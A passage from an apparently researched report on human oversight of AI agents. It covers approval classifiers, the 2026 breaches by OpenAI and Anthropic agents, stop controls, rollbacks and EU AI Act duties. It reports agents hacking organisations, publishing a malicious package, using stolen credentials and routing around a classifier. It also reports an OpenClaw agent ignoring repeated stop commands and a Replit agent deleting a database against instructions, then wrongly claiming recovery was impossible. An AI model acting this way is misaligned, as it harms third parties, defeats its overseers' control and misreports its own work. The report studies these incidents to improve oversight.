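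Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the results follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The real gain might be even smaller because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system has already accepted.

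The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is usual in tasks where people watch for something rare. It suggests that asking for approval more often could make each approval less careful.

The experiment may understate how careful people are. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some would surely have paid more attention to a command that threatened their own database. Anthropic also ran the study itself and used it to justify a change to its product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier. He wants more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims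 about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

More independent evidence comes from Apollo Research, which attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task.

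I think the experiment is still good evidence against relying on a person to approve every command. The testers had little at stake, but that can't easily explain a gap as large as 13.6% versus 89%, and even the freshest testers missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands.

### From approving to interrupting

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, with data up to early 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with experience of around 750 sessions. Over the same range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

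Users can step in only if they are watching. That is realistic for the median turn, which lasted about 45 seconds. But turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people would watch a screen for that long. The reasons for interrupting also had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A 9% interruption rate is evidence that users pay some attention to their work, but not that they would notice a dangerous command.

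Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Auto mode greatly reduces the number of decisions people have to make. When its classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In one internal case, the classifier stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers, which a warning after the session would have come too late to prevent.

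The arrangement has two weaknesses. A model that keeps looking for another route may find one that the classifier doesn't recognise, as OpenAI's model did with the token scanner. The classifier also returns a case to a person only after blocking it repeatedly, so the cases people see are likely to be harder than average. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Reviewers may do this better if they see only a few such requests a week, but the experiment did not test that.

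OpenAI's July monitor depends on a similar judgement by the user, who decides whether a paused session should continue. If users treat a pause like one more permission request, most will let the session resume. They might give a pause the attention they give to plans if pauses are rare and clearly explained.

### When nobody is watching

The longest delays in 2026 occurred when no warning reached anyone. Two of the best-documented cases again involved agents that were being tested internally without the safeguards that public products have.

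Early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC), an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents the government released to parliament in November.

| Stage | Dates (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Length |
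|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal note of it | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| From the note to an email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to someone reading it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From the reading to taking the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | About 4 days |

The first stage was the longest, although OpenAI evidently had a record of the break-in. After the Hugging Face incident, it reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs and found the case. The second stage was a delay in deciding. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He said it had since learned to inform people even with partial information, according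 to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI didn't control the last two stages, but it made them longer by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which Services Australia's security staff check once a day. The staff then spent several days confirming that the vulnerability was real. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information, so the delay probably did little harm. But Kwon agreed that without the email, the breach might never have become known.

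In a similar case, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises, the earliest in April. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had left them connected. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that neither company knew about this until July.

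Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of internet access and suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified all three incidents by 24 July, told the organisations on 27 July and announced the breaches on 30 July. Anthropic therefore found the incidents among 141,006 runs within two days of starting to look, but nobody had looked for at least 12 weeks before that. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests* adds that Anthropic admitted it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts.

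In both cases the transcripts contained enough information to reveal the breach, and the delays had other causes. Anthropic took three days to tell the victims, while OpenAI took at least 29. Neither company was quick enough to affect what its agents were doing.

Faster review alone might not have been enough in one of Anthropic's incidents. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, because it expected a fictional company's computers to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. A response that only just met OpenAI's August targets would have taken that whole hour. PyPI's security systems removed the package without any warning from Anthropic.

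OpenAI says it now detects and reports incidents faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company monitors models in training in real time and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he claimed this allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The company is still reviewing its older records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to tests from November 2025. According to Information Age, it covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

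The 48-hour delay in New South Wales is a large improvement on the 83 days between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email. If the alarm also led someone to end the run immediately, the agent could do nothing more. But anyone else who found the same weakness could still have exploited the government's website during those two days.

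## What can an overseer stop, undo or change?

A quick alert helps only if someone who receives it can act. An overseer who learns that an agent is doing harm might send it a message, unplug the machine it works on, or ask the developer to withdraw the model. These measures differ greatly in how much of the agent they affect, and a person who can read every log may be unable to take any of them.

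Stopping an agent also doesn't repair what it has already done. The run that closed Martin Keller's account took 9.4 seconds and had ended before anyone noticed. The bank still had to restore his account and keep the agent from making the same mistake with another customer.

### From a message to new weights

The table lists nine interventions, roughly in order of scope. The last column covers a user watching a single run on a screen. Products and contracts vary, so the entries describe the usual case.

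| Intervention | Who can usually do it | What it may leave running | Can the watching user do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent a message | User | The whole run, if the model doesn't comply | Yes |
| Interrupt a step | User or deployer | Programs that the step has already started | Usually |
| Pause the session | User, deployer or hosting company | Sub-agents and scheduled jobs outside the session | Often |
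| Revoke a credential | Deployer, or the service that accepts it | Work that doesn't need that credential | Only for the user's own accounts |
| Cut the network | Whoever runs the machine | Local work, and jobs already sent elsewhere | Only on the user's own machine |
| End the process | Whoever runs the machine | Separate processes, and copies on other machines | Only on the user's own machine |
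| Suspend an account | The company that provides the model or service | Agents that use other accounts | No |
| Withdraw a model version | Developer | Other versions, and copies that people have downloaded | No |
| Retrain the model | Developer, or anyone else with the weights | Instances of the old version | No |

A message works only if the harness adds it to the model's context, which may not happen until the current step ends, and the model then follows it. An interruption doesn't need the model's cooperation, because the harness itself stops waiting for the model or kills the command it is running. If that command has started a second program in the background, however, the second program may keep running. If a request has already reached the bank's database, the database will carry it out even though the harness never reads the reply.

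Pausing a session preserves its context and files, so an overseer can inspect them and let the run continue if the alarm was false. Ending the process is more final, but it destroys anything the harness held only in memory. An overseer who has a minute would do better to pause the session, copy the record and then end the process.

Revoking a credential works even if nobody knows where the agent is running, because the service rejects the credential. Revocation can take effect late, since some services accept a token until it expires without checking for revocation. It also fails against an agent that can create new credentials for itself, as OpenAI's agents could during the internal evaluation of July 2026.

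The effect of cutting the network depends on where the model runs. A coding agent on a laptop usually relies on a model on the developer's servers, so without a connection the harness can't get another tool call and the loop stops. If the model's weights are on the laptop, the agent can keep changing local files.

Suspending an account stops every instance that uses it, including those working properly. Withdrawing a model version can affect many companies at once. Nearly all of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, though nine let customers choose models from different developers, so those nine might recover quickly.

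A person who has only exported logs, such as an outside auditor, can't do any of these things and has to ask someone else to act. The people with the best record may not be the right ones to ask. In the bank's case, the model's developer may hold the tool call that named account 4417, but it can't reopen the account. The bank's database staff can reopen it, but they have no reason to doubt the closure, because their log shows it was made under a valid credential. The manager who receives Martin Keller's complaint may have neither the log nor permission to switch the agent off.

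### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue could clearly see what her AI agent was doing but had very little control over it. PC Gamer identifies Yue as director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers and instruct through a messaging app. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to.

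Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post of 23 February and describes her screenshot. Yue's phone showed the commands as the agent ran them, including one to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. She told the agent not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and Yue ran to the Mac mini where it was running. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop until she killed all the processes on the host.

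Yue said the same instructions had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a harness replaces older text in the context with a shorter version. The shorter version left out her instruction to wait. If the harness had blocked every delete command that lacked approval, compaction would not have removed this rule, because the restriction would have been in the software rather than the conversation.

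The reason her later messages failed is less clear. The harness may have held them back while the agent was busy, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. A proper stop control would have worked in either case if she could have reached it from her phone. She could perhaps also have cut off the agent's access in her email account's settings, but few people would think of that within three minutes.

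This account comes from Yue alone, but her screenshot supports the main points, and she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her. Some of the damage could probably be undone, since Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

### Stop controls in thirty products

Other products' controls vary widely. The Index, which describes products available at the end of 2025, found that 20 of its 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) had no documented way to stop the agent, even though it ran autonomously. Two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, gave users no easy way to step in before the agent finished its task.

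On some business platforms, a company could only stop all its agents or withdraw the whole deployment. A bank using such a platform might hesitate to act on a suspicion about one agent, because it would have to shut down the service for all its customers while it investigated.

Products also differed in what they let people see. Ten provided detailed traces of the agent's actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached the rate limit. For many business agents, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs. Since only ten products had detailed traces, at most a third can have combined them with a documented way to stop the agent.

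A stop button is also of little use when nobody is there to press it. On six of the business platforms, events such as a new email or a database change could start an agent without human involvement. HubSpot Breeze required approval for actions by default, but customers could set up agents that ran in the background without approval. HubSpot supplies the platform, OpenAI supplies the model, and the customer writes the configuration. The Index describes this kind of agent as a joint product, with no contributor fully able to see or control what the others contribute.

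These figures describe documentation, and the researchers did not test the controls. A product may have a stop option that its documentation omits, or a documented one that fails when a user needs it. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some products have changed since then, so the figures are better evidence of how little companies disclosed than of what their agents can do today.

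### Checkpoints and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment, and a rollback returns the system to that state. A rollback works almost perfectly for files only the agent has touched, but less well for anything other people also use. Suppose the bank notices the wrongful closure after three hours and restores its whole database from a copy made just before it. Martin Keller gets his account back, but every other customer loses three hours of deposits and payments.

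Write S for the state of the database before the run, a for the closure, and b for everyone else's transactions since then:

```
database now:          b(a(S))
after a rollback:      S
what the bank wants:   b(S)
```

The bank needs a compensating action, a new action that counteracts an old one without undoing later work. It could reopen account 4417 and restore its balance.

Compensation gets harder once other programs have reacted to the mistake. If a program cancelled Martin Keller's standing payments overnight because it found the account closed, reopening the account won't restore them, and the bank has to find and reverse the cancellation separately. If his rent was due that morning, the bank can only pay it late and cover the penalty.

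An overseer who has a good copy can roll back to it without understanding what the agent did. A compensating action depends much more on the logs, because the overseer has to know what changed and what was there before. A deployer with regular backups but poor logs may be able to undo a mistake only by also undoing everything else that changed since the backup was made.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission. Lemkin was able to roll back the deletion, although the agent had told him he couldn't.

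According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, Replit told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He later found that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, so the accounts agree that he got it back but differ on how.

The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, so the agent's answer to Lemkin about recovery was wrong. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. An overseer can't easily tell which is true during an emergency, and it is safer to check the product's documentation or ask its staff than to rely on an agent's account of what can be recovered.

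The documentation also said that a rollback discards the AI's conversation context along with later edits by the user. A user who restores the data this way may delete part of the evidence of what went wrong, and should copy the conversation first.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases, where an agent can try things out, from the production databases that live applications use. It also improved its rollback systems and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is probably the most valuable change. The agent could ignore Lemkin's instruction not to change anything, but it can't delete a production database it has no access to. Replit controlled that access for all its users, while Lemkin would have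 seen only a normal-looking display before the deletion.

### Effects that nobody can reverse

Some effects can't be rolled back or compensated for. If the bank's agent emails Maria Keller's account details to a stranger, the bank can ask the stranger to delete the message but can't make them forget it. Deleting the bank's copy would only remove a record of the mistake.

The harm from a disclosure depends partly on whether the secret can be replaced. A bank that discovers a leaked password can change it, which makes the old one useless. It still has to search its logs for anything a thief did with the old password before the change. The bank can't replace a customer's medical history or date of birth. Payments fall in between, because the bank may recover the money, but only if the receiving bank cooperates and the recipient hasn't spent it.

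A deployer can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them. The bank could mark an account as closed but keep everything in place for 30 days, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. An overseer who responds before the hold ends can cancel the action. The ten-minute hold would help when a monitor raises an alert, but not when a complaint arrives a week later. For closures, the bank could write to the account's owner when the 30 days begin, so that Martin Keller could object before he lost anything.

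Delays annoy customers who want something done immediately, so a deployer would reasonably delay only actions that are both harmful when wrong and hard to reverse. The deployer has to identify these actions before the agent runs, because an overseer who reads the logs afterwards will find an irreversible action too late to delay it.

### Editing a message and resuming

Checkpoints can also help explain a failure. A developer can return an agent to an earlier point, change one message and let the run continue. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for this.

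In initial interviews, five Microsoft developers who built systems of several agents complained that long conversations were tedious to read and that they had to restart a run from the beginning to test any change. Because language models' outputs are random, the same error might not appear the next time. Some developers wanted breakpoints, which programmers use to halt ordinary software at a chosen line and inspect it.

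AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each message is processed. When a developer resets to a message, the tool restores each agent's state from that point and starts a new branch of the conversation. The developer can edit the message before resuming, and the old branch remains available for comparison. The tool has to restore the agents' state as well as shorten the transcript, because an agent that browses the web, for example, would otherwise still have the wrong page open.

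The restored state is only approximate. For the web-browsing agent, AGDebugger saves the address of the page and the position on it, but not the programs running inside the page or anything on the website's servers. Epperson and colleagues call this good enough because the agent looks at the page again before it continues. That is true for looking up facts, but if the agent had bought something between the checkpoint and the reset, it could buy the same thing again after resuming.

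Epperson and colleagues tested the tool with 14 people who had experience with language models. The agents had failed at two web research tasks. One was to find how many at-bats a baseball player had in 1977, and the other was to find which US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The logs of these attempts contained 71 and 90 messages.

In the first part of the study, six people looked for the errors in both logs, once with the full tool and once with a version that couldn't reset messages. They had 15 minutes for each log and read for about ten minutes before trying an edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full one.

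In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer on one task. Only two succeeded. The eight made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions. For example, one person told the web-browsing agent to sort a table by walks and report the first row, instead of asking it to find the player with the most walks. Both people who succeeded had edited messages near the beginning of the conversation. Later edits often had little visible effect, perhaps because the long history before them influenced the model more.

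Participants rated the ability to reset and edit messages at 4.9 out of 5, but this is stronger evidence that they found the tool interesting than that it fixes agents. Two of eight attempts succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%, and nobody tried the second part without the tool for comparison. A longer session might have gone better. Still, most participants couldn't get the right answer in half an hour, even with relevant experience, a list of the errors and full control over the agents' messages, so locating a fault evidently doesn't make it easy to correct.

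Participants also had trouble telling whether an edit had worked, since a run may succeed or fail by chance. Epperson and colleagues suggest repeating the same edit several times. If the agents would have succeeded in 20% of attempts without any edit, a useless edit will appear to work one time in five. The chance that it will appear to work three times in a row is much smaller:

```
0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%
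```

Anyone using a tool like this needs control of the harness, and every agent needs code to save and restore its state. A bank that runs its own agents could add that code. A customer who only sees a hosted agent's transcript could copy the messages into another system, but couldn't restore the original agent's state.

### Changing what the agent does next time

An overseer who has found the fault has several ways to keep it from recurring, most of which don't involve the model. The bank could tell its agent to check account holders' names, but the agent may not follow the instruction, or compaction may remove it. It would be more reliable to rewrite the `close_account` tool so that it requires the customer's identity and closes only that customer's accounts, because this check works whatever the model writes. The bank can make this change without the developer's help.

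If the bank wants the model itself to stop confusing the numbers, the transcript can supply a test case. The bank saves everything the model received before span 4, records that the right account was 4471, and gives the same input to each new version of the model. One correct answer is weak evidence of improvement, because the old version may also have chosen correctly most of the time. If the old version made the mistake in 2% of repeated attempts, the bank would need about 150 attempts without the mistake (3 ÷ 0.02, the same limit that auditors face with random queries) to be reasonably confident of any improvement on this one case.

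The developer can also turn the transcript into a training example by replacing the faulty tool call with a correct one. Training on this example adjusts the model's weights to make the correct call more likely in that context. A single example might teach the model to prefer 4471, which would be useless for other customers, so the developer would want many examples with different names, numbers and orders. The developer would also need to test the new version on unrelated tasks, because the same weights produce all of the model's behaviour.

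Only someone with the weights can do this training. The bank could do it with a model it had downloaded. Some developers have sold fine-tuning as a remote service, where the customer sends examples and the developer's machines train a separate version. The customer can't change the model that everyone else uses. A developer with a zero-retention contract may have no copy of the transcript that shows the fault. The bank would have to send a copy, but first it would have to decide whether it could lawfully share the Kellers' data.

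Even successful retraining fixes a fault only where people use the new version. A deployer that has set its agents to use an older version will still have the fault until it switches, and nobody can force an update on a copy running on private hardware.

### Legal duties to record and to stop

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these abilities, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. The Act places duties on providers (roughly, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market) and on deployers.

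| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider, partly through measures for the deployer to carry out | A design that lets people monitor, override and halt the system |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent overseers, monitoring, suspension when a risk appears, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |

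The European Commission's *Article 12* specifies the purpose of logs more than their contents. Logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. The article sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't specify whether logs must include tool arguments or written reasoning. A log too sparse to identify account 4417 would arguably be inadequate, but a regulator or court would have to decide.

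Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* set out rules under which providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months, though other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this minimum. The rules cover only logs under the company's control, so a customer whose agent runs entirely on someone else's servers may have no logs to keep.

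The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt a system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Reaching a safe state is demanding for an agent. If it has taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another, halting it immediately leaves the money in neither account, so the procedure has to complete or reverse the transfer. The article also requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. This is easy when the output is a recommendation about a job applicant, but much harder when it is an email the agent has already sent.

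Article 26 comes closest to requiring that the people who watch a system can also act. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A company would have difficulty meeting these duties if its overseers had a read-only dashboard and nobody had the authority to switch the system off.

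None of the four articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them shortly before that date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the listed high-risk purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with regulated products. Even then, they probably won't cover general-purpose tools such as OpenClaw and Replit's agent, unless someone uses the tools for one of the high-risk purposes.

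In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, a narrower law he signed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state but contains no comparable shutdown requirement.
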